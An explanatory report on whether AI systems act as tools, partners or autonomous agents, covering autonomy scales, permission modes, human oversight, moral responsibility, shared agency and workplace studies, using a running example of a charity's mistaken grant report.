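# Tool, partner or autonomous agent: how an AI system's role affects responsibility and oversight

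## What makes an AI system a tool, a partner or an agent?

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from many examples and uses them to produce text, images, video or other material. The most familiar kind, the large language model, breaks a request into fragments called tokens, turns them into numbers and computes what text is likely to come next. The UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2025) explains that this text is plausible but can still be wrong, so the people who use the model have to check it.

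Most people would call an AI system a tool if a writer has it tidy a sentence, and an agent if the writer gives it a goal and leaves it to work alone. Between these cases, when the writer and the system revise a draft together, people start to speak of a partner or a collaborator. These words carry assumptions about who did the work and who should answer for it.

A model on its own only produces output. *From Prompts to Context* (Lê, Abel and Laforge, 2026) distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include search, memory and connections to other software. Those connections make an AI agent possible. The model receives a goal and produces text requesting an operation, such as a database query. The surrounding program runs the query and returns the result, and the model produces its next request. This repeats until the system reaches the goal or something stops it. Unlike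 earlier generative AI, agents "can act, with direct effects on their environment", according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

"Agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that computer scientists have used the word in different ways since the 1970s. Leading AI companies still define it differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which the model directs its own process and use of software. A program that handled a refund from start to finish by following a fixed script would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* adds that agents adapt to changing circumstances,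 and it reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work for long periods with little supervision.

In this report, an AI agent is a system that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it, using software, accounts or other services. "Chooses" means that the system's output, rather than a person's instruction, determines what happens next, and does not imply that the system has a mind.

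### Three tests

Lê and colleagues classify uses of generative AI as tool, partner or autonomous agent according to how closely a person specifies the task, how much initiative the AI takes in carrying it out, and how much it shapes decisions along the way. Their examples include grammar correction as a tool, an AI research assistant that analyses data and suggests where to look next as a partner, and a system that manages a content pipeline through many stages as an agent.

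All of these criteria concern how the work is done. Responsibility also depends on whether anyone can catch a mistake before the work takes effect. Agents act autonomously, which makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). So the tests used here are who sets the goal, who chooses the steps, and who can stop or change the work before it takes effect.

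| | Tool | Partner | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The person, in detail | The person, though the system's suggestions may reshape it | The person, in outline |
| Who chooses the steps? | The person | Both | Mostly the system |
| Who can stop or change the work? | The person, who takes over the output as their own work | The person, who can edit or take over the system's part at any time | Whoever has set up a stopping point, if anyone has |

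A person sets the overall goal whether the AI system is a tool, a partner or an agent, so asking who sets the goal separates the roles less sharply than one might expect. The roles differ more in how much the goal leaves open. For example, "shorten this paragraph" leaves little open, while "get the report in by Friday" leaves open which figures go into the report.

The tests can also point to different roles for the same system. For example, a system may choose every step but need a person to approve each one, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. By the definition above, it is still an agent, though a closely supervised one. Researchers have built graded scales of autonomy to capture such cases. Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can be a partner in a fuller sense than sharing work, which is all the term means here.

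### One grant report, three arrangements

Suppose a charity runs a reading course for children. This year 412 enrolled and 287 finished. The charity's funder wants to know how many finished, and in each version of this example the report it receives gives the figure as 412.

**(a) The system as a tool.** An employee has written a paragraph that gives both numbers correctly. She asks the model to shorten it, and the new version wrongly gives 412 as the number of children who completed the course. She pastes it into the report and sends the report to the funder. She could have found the error in seconds by comparing the new version with her own paragraph, and she could have stopped it because nothing could reach the funder except through her. The model's developer might have built a more accurate model, but had no way of checking this charity's attendance.

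**(b) The system as a partner.** She pastes in her notes and a spreadsheet and asks for help planning the report. The model proposes opening with the number of children who finished, she agrees, and they draft it section by section. The model mistakenly takes the figure from the enrolment column. She rewrites the opening twice, cuts a section, leaves the number alone and sends the report. She can change the text as freely as in the first version, but she has no sign that anything is wrong. The number looks checked because it was part of a plan she approved and she kept it through two rewrites. To find the error, she would have to go back to the spreadsheet.

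**(c) The system as an agent.** She gives the system access to the charity's records and to her account on the funder's website, and tells it to complete and file the report by Friday. It queries the records, picks the enrolment figures, writes the report and submits it. She receives a confirmation. Nobody at the charity saw the figures before the funder did. She could have known that such systems make mistakes, but not that this one had. Her chance to prevent the mistake came when she let the system file the report without showing it to her first.

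In this last version, other people could also have prevented the error. The charity, as the deployer (the party that puts the system into service), could have forbidden unattended filing. The developer, which builds the system, could have made it pause before a submission that no one can withdraw, or list the source of every number. As the employee hands over more of the work, the opportunity to prevent the error moves earlier, from reading the text to setting up the task, and part of it passes to people who will never see the report.

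The same model can be a tool, a partner or an agent, so its role depends on what people ask it to do and what access they give it. All three roles can even occur in a single session. An employee might ask the system to shorten a paragraph, then to help with the outline, and later to finish the document and send it. That last request, together with the access she has granted, turns the system from a partner into an agent, and she could easily make it without noticing the change.

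The funder may be unable to tell which version took place. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) compares AI that edits a person's existing text with AI that creates new text from a brief request, and notes that the difference may leave little or no trace in the text. An inquiry into the false figure would need the session record and the account settings.

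### What the system may do, and what people call it

A role, as used so far, consists of the system's permissions and its place in the work. The permissions are unusually easy to see in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product. Its documentation lists several "permission modes", which set what the model may do without asking. In manual mode, the product stops for the user's approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it reads files and proposes changes, but ordinarily cannot edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. In auto mode, a second model reviews the actions instead of the user. The user can switch modes mid-session with a keystroke.

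Companies can also change how much autonomy a system has by default. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that from 14 August new sessions on several of its plans would start in auto mode unless the customer had already chosen another default. Someone who had been approving each action could then have an automated check do it instead, having seen a notice on the screen but not chosen the change. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, users also grant Claude Code more autonomy themselves as they gain experience, and new users let it proceed without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions.

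Identifying an AI system's role requires looking at both its settings and the user's request. Permissions limit what a system can do but do not show what it did. A system that is allowed to file reports is still a tool on a day when it only rewords sentences. An agent in manual mode remains an agent, because the model still works out the steps, even though the user can veto them.

A system's label may not match what it does. The charity's handbook might call the system a writing tool while its account settings let it file reports with funders, and the employee would still have no chance to read the report first. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) offers some evidence that labels and activity are only loosely related. The study sorts 366 titles and abstracts of research on generative AI in higher education by the main way each one presents the technology. Texts that presented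 it as a tool most often described the AI as doing something, about 119 times per hundred texts, compared with about 88 for texts that presented it as a conversational partner. The count is based on which words appear near each other, and it measures how scholars write, not what the systems did. It is still consistent with Poudyal's conclusion that responsibility "cannot be read off labels alone", since a so-called tool may do most of the thinking and a so-called partner may work under tight control.

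Labels can still affect how people behave. According to *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), a user who regards a system as a collaborator may defer to its apparent judgment and watch it less closely, even while knowing that it understands nothing. Confusion about a system's role can also make people reluctant to use it. Lassiter and Bent describe a study in which some users misjudged when they needed to take over from an agent, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

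### Responsibility, accountability and liability

Whoever is responsible for an outcome deserves the credit or blame for it. Whoever is accountable must explain it to others and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or suffer a penalty. These can fall on different parties. In the partner version, the employee is at least partly to blame for failing to check the figure. The charity's director, who knew nothing about it, has to explain it to the funder. If the grant agreement requires repayment after false reporting, the charity itself owes the money.

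Poudyal breaks accountability into parts, which makes it easier to see when one is missing. A specific person must answer to an audience for a particular claim or decision, by doing something specific to a known standard, with some consequence for failure. For the grant report, this could mean that the employee must check every figure against the records, following the funder's reporting rules, and that if she does not, the charity corrects the report and informs the funder. The sentence "The charity uses AI responsibly" includes almost none of these parts. In Poudyal's sample, the phrase "responsible AI" or "responsible GenAI" appeared 83 times, but no sentence described an AI system as responsible for anything, and the only one that linked AI with accountability was a denial that AI is accountable.

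"Responsibility" also has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the duties that come with a role, causing an event, liability, and the capacity to be answerable. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* starts from this division. In the tool version, the model caused the false figure when it shortened the paragraph, but causing something is not enough for blame. The newer version of the encyclopedia entry adds that people assign responsibility both backward, to find who was at fault, and forward, to settle who must do what. The Singapore Consensus describes responsibility for managing the risks of agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects. These are forward-looking duties, so the funder could not use the list to determine who was at fault for the 412.

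Philosophers usually require two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over the action, and their state of knowledge must make it fair to hold them accountable for the action and its consequences. Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. In the tool version, the employee had control, and the knowledge she needed was in front of her. In the partner version, she had control but didn't know that anything was wrong. In the agent version, she had neither control nor the relevant knowledge at the moment of filing.

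The usual view treats control and knowledge as separate conditions for moral responsibility. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Alfred Mele, Neil Levy and some others hold that knowledge is part of control. If they are right, the employee in the partner version had less control over the error than her power to edit any line suggested, because she didn't know which line to edit.

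Whether the employee is to blame also depends on what "could have known" means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* discusses whether people deserve blame only if they are actually aware of acting wrongly, or whether it is enough that they could have become aware of what makes the act wrong. If blame requires actual awareness, the employee in the partner version is to blame only if she knew she was cutting a corner. If the capacity is enough, she is to blame even if she didn't know, because she had the spreadsheet and could have looked. In the agent version, she could at least have foreseen that a report filed without her seeing it might contain a mistake, so any blame is for her decision to hand over the filing, and how much she deserves depends on how reasonable that decision was. If the system had already filed twenty accurate reports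 for her, she deserves little. If the charity had required her to use the system and given her no way to hold a report back, it is hard to see what she is to blame for.

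## How are degrees of autonomy defined and measured?

An AI agent can file a charity's grant report without review, or it can first wait for an employee to approve it, which gives her a chance to catch a false figure. Researchers grade such differences on scales of autonomy, the oldest of which come from work on remote-controlled machines.

### Before generative AI

In the 1970s, engineers began using computers to help control undersea vehicles remotely. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) distinguished ten levels of automation by how much control the operator keeps. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3 and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within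 a set time. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, and the person has less and less say over whether it reports back. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

If the employee never answers, the grant report is late at level 5, but at level 6 the false report goes to the funder. Level 5 keeps a human in the loop, while level 6 is close to having a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene.

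A single autonomy score doesn't show which part of the job the computer has taken over. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore graded four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. In the partner version of the grant report, the employee made the final decision and filed the report herself, but the system had gathered the figures, and the mistake arose at that stage. A scale based only on who filed the report would have rated her control as high. Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. The employee types less, for instance, but she now has to check numbers that she did not collect.

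The car industry uses a single scale of driving automation, from level 0, where the driver does everything, to level 5, where the car needs no driver. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's AI agents by risk, cites this scale as an example of how levels can serve as a basis for regulation.

### The AI's role and the user's role

Two newer scales name each level after a role. The 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, which appears in Lassiter and Bent's survey, uses the role of the AI, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses the role of the user.

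| Level | Morris and colleagues: the AI is a… | Feng and colleagues: the user is a… |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool | Operator |
| 2 | Consultant | Collaborator |
| 3 | Collaborator | Consultant |
| 4 | Expert | Approver |
| 5 | Agent | Observer |

"Consultant" and "collaborator" appear in both columns, at different levels. For Morris and colleagues, an AI consultant does substantial work, but only when a person asks it to. For Feng and colleagues, the agent leads the work and the user is the consultant who advises it. A company's description of its product as "level 3" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the scale. Morris and colleagues also reserve the word "agent" for full autonomy, which would exclude most systems now called agents.

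Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one request, from a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. Only the user's role changes from level to level; the model, the software it can use and the computer it works on stay the same.

As an operator, the user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report when she clicks for a summary, and offers to complete her code when she starts analysing a dataset. She controls the work throughout, because the agent takes only actions she has requested or approved.

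As a collaborator, she receives a draft plan and can add, change or delete steps. She gives the agent the reports to read and keeps the hypotheses and data analysis for herself. When the agent runs into a paywall, it notifies her, and she decides it can skip the article. She can edit anything it adds to their shared document and take over its work at any time, for example if it starts citing references that do not exist.

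A user in the consultant role may no longer be able to take over from the agent. If she wants it to hold off on the data until she has seen its research questions, she has to tell the agent, which then rewrites the plan. The agent asks her which parts of the literature to explore and whether its sources are reliable. She can pause it, comment on its draft and have it redo a step, but she can't freely edit the text herself.

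An approver makes some of her most important choices before the work begins, when she lists the actions that will need her approval. The agent then shows its plan without asking for comments and chooses the datasets itself. It asks her for any password or access key it needs, and later asks her to confirm the format of the report. If she rejects the format, it offers others.

An observer makes the request and receives a finished report with code and charts. While the agent works, she can read a log of what it is doing, but her only control is an emergency switch that shuts everything down.

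In the terms used so far, the operator is using a tool, and the collaborator has a partner, since she can take over whenever she likes. From level 3 upward, the system is an AI agent. The approver has less control than her title suggests, even if she reads every request. In the example, the agent asks her about the format of the report but not about the datasets behind it. Likewise, the charity's employee might see a box that asks whether to submit the report but contains no figures.

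Feng and colleagues do not treat higher levels as better. They consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes expert work and level 4 to tasks with many small decisions. They write that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except in closed test environments and for work so complex that involving a person would make the result worse.

### Autonomy, capability and agency

Since one model can work at all five levels, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. A developer can make a highly capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a much weaker one run alone on a simple task.

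They also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised calculations in the background all day. An agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps stopping to ask the user what to do. A developer who wants to limit the harm an agent can do may therefore either restrict the tools it can use or require it to check with the user more often.

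Companies could apply the same separation when they decide what an agent may do. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes grading an agent's capability on five levels, from assistants up to systems comparable to managers, and setting its allowed autonomy separately. The grade informs that decision but does not determine it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that who authorises an action has no effect on whether it can be undone. If the funder allows no withdrawals, the charity cannot take back its report, whether or not the employee approved the filing.

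Autonomy depends partly on capability, however. A level 4 agent must recognise which actions are consequential enough to need approval, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. An agent that can't do this reliably may take consequential actions without asking, even though its user is nominally the approver.

Another scale, by Mirsky, runs from 0 to 5. To reach level 3, an agent has to notice when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a study of agents that sent email, ran commands and managed files on their own but reached only level 2. An agent that hands work back more often might thus rate higher on Mirsky's scale but lower on Feng and colleagues'.

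### Disagreement over full autonomy

Lassiter and Bent compare four scales, including those of Morris and Feng and one from the OECD. The OECD scale has four steps: the system only makes recommendations, acts if a person approves, acts unless a person stops it, or acts without human involvement.

The remaining scale, from *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), is adapted from the levels of driving automation. It grades autonomy from 0 to 5 according to how much a system can do without outside direction. The paper adds three dimensions: efficacy (how far the system can change its surroundings), the complexity of the goals it can pursue, and generality (the range of tasks it can handle). Efficacy depends partly on where the system acts, so a system with a small effect on the physical world gets the same efficacy grade, 3, as one with a moderate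 effect that reaches the world only through people.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems that were well known at the time:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with access to software) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (self-driving car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

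AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are both graded at autonomy level 3, but AlphaGo could affect only a game, while Claude could operate a computer. If a regulator required the same supervision for every system at that level, the rule would be either pointless for AlphaGo or too weak for Claude. The grades also apply to a particular setup rather than to a model, since new software or a new use can change them.

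*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) instead uses levels that rise as users give less input and as developers write less of the code that determines what happens. The calculator agent would be hard to place on this scale because it needs no input from the user, but its developers may have written every step.

These differences affect even the question of whether fully autonomous agents exist. Lassiter and Bent write that none are in operation yet. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 products, places several at level 5, the top of Feng's scale. Both statements can be true. For Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, a fully autonomous system can perform all tasks without oversight. On Feng's scale, an agent is fully autonomous if the user has no way to step in, so a developer can get even a mediocre product to level 5 by leaving out the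 controls.

### Measuring and certifying a level

Most tests of agents measure how many tasks they complete, which shows capability rather than autonomy. Feng and colleagues propose measuring how much help an agent needs instead. In their "assisted evaluation", a person or another AI system stands by as the user, and the test proceeds as follows:

1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, T.
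2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at level 4. The user keeps a record of their involvement.
4. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and so on down the scale.
5. Once the agent reaches T, the tester assigns a level from the record of the user's involvement.

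An agent's rating is the highest level at which its success rate, with the help typical of that level, is at least T. Suppose an agent succeeds on 60 percent of the tasks alone (level 5), 70 percent with approvals (level 4) and 85 percent with advice (level 3). It would be rated level 3 if T is 80 percent, but level 5 if T is 60 percent. Testing down from level 5 takes five rounds for a level 1 agent, so the tester can save time by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down from there.

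The procedure is only a sketch, and it fits poorly with the idea that autonomy is separate from capability. An agent that never asks for anything, gives its user no controls and gets most tasks wrong is at level 5 by Feng and colleagues' definition, because it acts without user involvement. But it never earns a level in the assisted evaluation, because it fails the unaided round and cannot use any help in the later ones. People would especially want to identify such an agent. A tester would have to record both what the user can do and how much help the agent needs to succeed.

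Feng and colleagues propose that a developer could use such test results to apply for an "autonomy certificate", a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, along with an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The outside body would run its own private tests, then either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A certificate would cover one set of technical specifications in one environment, so the developer would have to renew it if, for example, the agent were given access to a new database.

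Other developers could read the certificate before combining agents. If every agent in a group is at level 1, for example, they will all wait for instructions. However, a low level does not guarantee low risk. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that can earn money on its own and one that needs a user's approval to do so pose similar risks if the approval is a simple click.

### Levels in practice

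The level of autonomy a system is designed to have may not match its level in use. Researchers found this problem with older kinds of automation too. Jamieson and Skraaning agree with a critic of levels-of-automation models that these models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

Staufer and colleagues surveyed products by reading public documents and trying some demos, but did not test the agents' behaviour. They found that most products operate across a range of levels. ChatGPT Agent handles requests from answering questions (level 1) to acting on websites (level 4) in a single chat window, so users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences. Businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to build their own agents. People work at levels 1 to 3 while setting an agent up, but the finished agent can run at level 5 whenever a database entry changes. Four of the 30 products,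 including HubSpot's, had no documented way to stop an agent that was running on its own. If the documents are complete, users of these four products have even less control than Feng and colleagues' observer, who can switch the agent off.

Data on actual use come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers Claude Code. People with around 750 sessions behind them let it work without any approvals in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the share for new users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

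This pattern doesn't fit neatly on Feng and colleagues' scale, because an agent that asks for less input on that scale also gives its user less room to intervene. An experienced Claude Code user may receive no requests for approval, as at level 5, but can still stop the work and redirect it, as at level 2. Separate measures of how often the agent must ask and what the user can do without being asked would therefore be more informative.

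Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the work. The evidence for this is mixed. In about a third of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who approve each step also have less reason to interrupt.

The study gives firmer support to the idea that capability alone does not determine autonomy. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length of the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, without jumping when new models came out. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds.

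These figures date from before Anthropic replaced user approval with automated checks as the default on several plans. Sessions without manual approvals will now be weaker evidence of how much autonomy users have chosen to give.

### How much involvement do workers want?

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) grades tasks rather than systems. Its Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction from the scales of autonomy. At H1 the AI handles the task entirely on its own, at H3 the person and the AI are equal partners, and at H5 the AI cannot function without continuous human involvement.

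Between January and May 2025, the researchers collected ratings from 1,500 US workers on 844 tasks in 104 occupations. They also had 52 AI experts rate what was technically feasible. In 47 of the occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Workers and experts gave the same rating for only 26.9 percent of tasks, and for 47.5 percent the workers wanted more human involvement than the experts thought necessary. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The experts reserved H5 for mathematicians and aerospace engineers, but they were judging the AI of early 2025, and their rating for mathematicians is already out of date.

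Shao and colleagues describe the workers' ratings as the level of involvement workers want, but the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone might think a task needs a lot of collaboration and still prefer to hand it over, or the reverse. H3 was the middle of five options, labelled "moderate collaboration", and a person might pick it without having an equal partnership in mind. The survey shows that workers and experts disagreed widely about what people need to do themselves, but it is weaker evidence that workers want AI as a partner.

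### Does a level show who is accountable?

In the grant report case, the charity's director would have to explain the false figure to the funder at any level of autonomy from 1 to 5, because the charity promised the report. This suggests that the level does not determine who is accountable, though *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* treats accountability for decisions as one of the things it determines. The level does help to show what the employee could have seen or stopped, and so whether she is to blame.

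An autonomy level describes only one user and one agent. Feng and colleagues give the example of a person who asks a chatbot a medical question, which the chatbot passes to a specialised medical agent. They count the chatbot as the medical agent's user. The person might work closely with the chatbot, at level 2, while the chatbot leaves the medical agent to run alone, at level 5. An investigator could not tell from either level whether the person could have caught a mistake by the medical agent.

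Several organisations may also have shaped what the agent does. Staufer and colleagues describe an agent built on a platform like HubSpot's as a joint product. The platform company cannot foresee every use, and the business that builds the agent cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. The level also doesn't show who chose it. An employee who watches a level 5 agent may have chosen that setup herself, or her employer may have given her only the log to read.

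## Can an AI system be a partner in the full sense?

So far, "partner" has meant only an AI system that shares the planning and the work with a person who can take over at any time. Between people, the word usually means more. If two colleagues write a grant report together and one copies the wrong figure, the other can ask for an explanation and expect help correcting it. Whether an AI system could be a partner in this sense depends partly on what acting together involves.

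### What acting together requires

Philosophers agree that people sometimes act together, such as when they go for a walk or paint a house, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*. They disagree about what distinguishes this from acting side by side. Two strangers on a crowded pavement may watch each other and adjust their steps to avoid colliding, but they are not taking a walk together.

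Michael Bratman's influential answer is that people who act together have intentions that fit together in a particular way. If two friends paint a house, his conditions are roughly as follows:

1. Each friend intends that the two of them paint the house, and not just that she paints her own part.
2. Each intends that they do it because both of them intend it, and through plans that mesh. They can use different brushes, but their plans don't mesh if one wants the house all red and the other wants it all blue.
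3. Each responds to what the other intends and does, in ways that help to get the house painted.
4. All of this is common knowledge: each friend knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

*Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*, a discussion of Bratman's book, explains that for the friends to count as acting together, their shared intention has to lead to the painted house through their responsiveness to each other. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists two further features from Bratman's earlier work: commitment to the joint activity and commitment to supporting each other. For example, if one friend's ladder breaks, the other helps her find a new one.

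In the partner version of the grant report, where the employee and a current language model draft the text together, the model meets the responsiveness condition best. It can adjust the rest of the report when she cuts a section, and defend or revise a claim when she questions it. Earlier AI systems often couldn't. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) gives the example of CheXpert, which reads chest X-rays. A radiologist who disagreed with CheXpert could only choose between its assessment and their own, whereas two clinicians who disagree can work out why, or arrive at a third diagnosis that neither had considered.

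It is less clear whether the model and the employee have meshing plans. The model's outline may divide the work sensibly, but a plan in Bratman's sense is also a commitment, which rules out other options and stays stable over time, as Yao (2026) explains in *Acting with AI*. If the employee asks for a different structure, the model will probably just write it, whereas a human co-author might object that they had already agreed on one. AI agents that work alone for hours have to keep to a plan for longer, so the difference between model and co-author may be one of degree.

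It is harder still to tell whether the model intends that the two of them write the report. If it often writes "we", it may only be repeating a pattern in the text it learned from. Coordinated behaviour doesn't settle the question either. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports experiments in which AI agents worked on their own tasks and could save information in a store that nobody had presented to them as shared. Some models left work there that other agents could use, and the agents succeeded jointly only through that store. The study's measurements do not show that any of the agents intended to coordinate.

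A friendly manner is poor evidence of an AI system's commitment, because developers can instruct the system to adopt one. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes Team Agent, a system placed in real teams with its own account in their chats, code repositories and shared documents. Its developers told it to adopt a friendly, social persona so that people would treat it as a teammate rather than just a tool. People show commitment by staying with a job when they would rather be doing something else, but it is unclear what the equivalent test would be for a model.

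The common knowledge condition depends on the first condition. If the employee can't tell whether the model intends anything, its intention can't be common knowledge between them, even if the model has one.

Yao concludes that AI agents create a "functional illusion" of shared activity. The agents adjust to feedback, break goals into steps and keep track of a long conversation, and users respond by trusting them more and checking them less, as the employee did with the false figure. But Yao mostly asserts that current systems lack shared intentions, and the work cited in support dates from 2004, long before modern language models. In his later work, Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, not that they are necessary, so a system that fails one of them might still be a partner on a looser account.

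Margaret Gilbert's rival theory puts less weight on what goes on inside each participant. As Bratman (2008) describes it, acting together rests on a joint commitment, which entitles each person to hold the other accountable for doing their part. A short exchange is enough to create one. If one person asks "Want to?" and the other says "Sure", each can then rebuke the other for not playing their role or for dividing the gains unfairly, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Shared Intentionality*. The employee can rebuke the model and will probably get an apology, but it's less clear that she was ever entitled to anything from it.

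### Objections to "collaborator" and "teammate"

The best-known philosophical objection, made in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (Evans, Robbins and Bryson, 2023), is that collaboration assumes parties of similar status who are capable of comparable forms of intentional action. Companies design AI systems as commercial products, and respect for human dignity may require a sharp line between real peers and false ones. But collaboration doesn't seem to require similar status in general. A father and his four-year-old can bake a cake together, although only the father is capable of much moral responsibility and he alone would answer for a kitchen fire.

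The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to designing AI systems as teammates. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his book, he writes that human teammates "are very different from computers" and worries that the metaphor will mislead and disappoint users. He would rather have designers build "supertools" such as digital cameras and autocompletion, "active appliances" such as dishwashers and pacemakers, and "tele-bots" such as Mars rovers and surgical robots, which people control from a distance. He accepts automation, since a pacemaker acts on its own, but he wants people to remain in control of powerful machines. In a lecture, he gives a reason based on responsibility: "Only humans are liable, legally and morally".

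Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With “Human-AI Collaboration”*, argues that calling AI a collaborator hides the labour of the people behind it. With ordinary software, the programmer gets credit for the program and the user for what they make with it, as with a camera maker and a photographer. AI also depends on people who label examples for it to learn from, such as the Kenyan workers, paid less than $2 an hour, whose labels helped to build ChatGPT's toxicity filters. A user who says she collaborated with an AI credits the machine with these people's skills. Sarkar therefore calls human-AI collaboration "human-human collaboration, distanced and disguised" and prefers the word "tool".

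Sarkar's objection would stand even if AI systems did excellent work, because it concerns who did that work. Calling the system a "tool" may not solve the problem. The camera comparison includes a toolmaker and a user but no data labeller, so a company could call its product a tool and still give the labellers no credit. The same question of who gets credit arises when people name an AI system as an author.

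The historian Yuval Noah Harari has said that AI is "not a tool, it is an agent", because it can make decisions and invent ideas by itself. Margaryan (2025) replies in *AI is not an agent* that machines currently cannot act with forethought and intention, or reflect on and regulate what they do, as agents can. Margaryan also rejects calling AI a collaborator, because this treats people and machines as equals. On this view, AI is an advanced tool that should remain firmly under human control.

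Harari and Margaryan use "agent" differently, so both could be right. For example, a system that files a charity's report by itself may choose every step without reflecting on anything. The statement "AI is a tool" combines a claim about what AI is with a claim about how people should use it, but calling a system a tool doesn't put it under anyone's control.

Companies also have a stake in which word is used. *Agents Without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) points out that a company may gain from persuading the public that its models are agents, since people can then blame an opaque neural network instead of the company. Calling the models tools could also benefit a company, by shifting blame to the user.

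### Evidence that AI can do a teammate's work

Supporters of partnership often describe systems they hope to build. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) call for "thought partners" that are reasonable, knowledgeable and trustworthy. These systems would model both the world and the person they work with, and reason about what that person knows or needs. A thought partner might notice that the employee always means "finished" when she writes "took part", and query the 412. This would make it more responsive and perhaps better able to mesh plans, but it wouldn't by itself give the employee anyone to hold accountable.

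*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current AI already provides some of the benefits of a colleague, in a field experiment with 791 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In a one-day online workshop, participants developed ideas for real problems in their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a system based on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Experts who did not know which condition each solution came from scored the 550 solutions from 1 to 10.

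| | Quality | Solutions in the top 10 percent | Change in positive emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | (baseline) | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Two people | +0.24 | 9.5% | +0.27 |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% | +0.46 |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% | +0.64 |

The quality and emotion figures are in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores vary. As percentages, the quality gains were about 6, 10 and 10.

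One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. The 0.13 gap between them is about as large as the uncertainty in either estimate, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is better than a colleague. AI also seemed to supply some of a colleague's expertise. When working alone without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff tended to propose commercial ones. This difference largely disappeared with AI.

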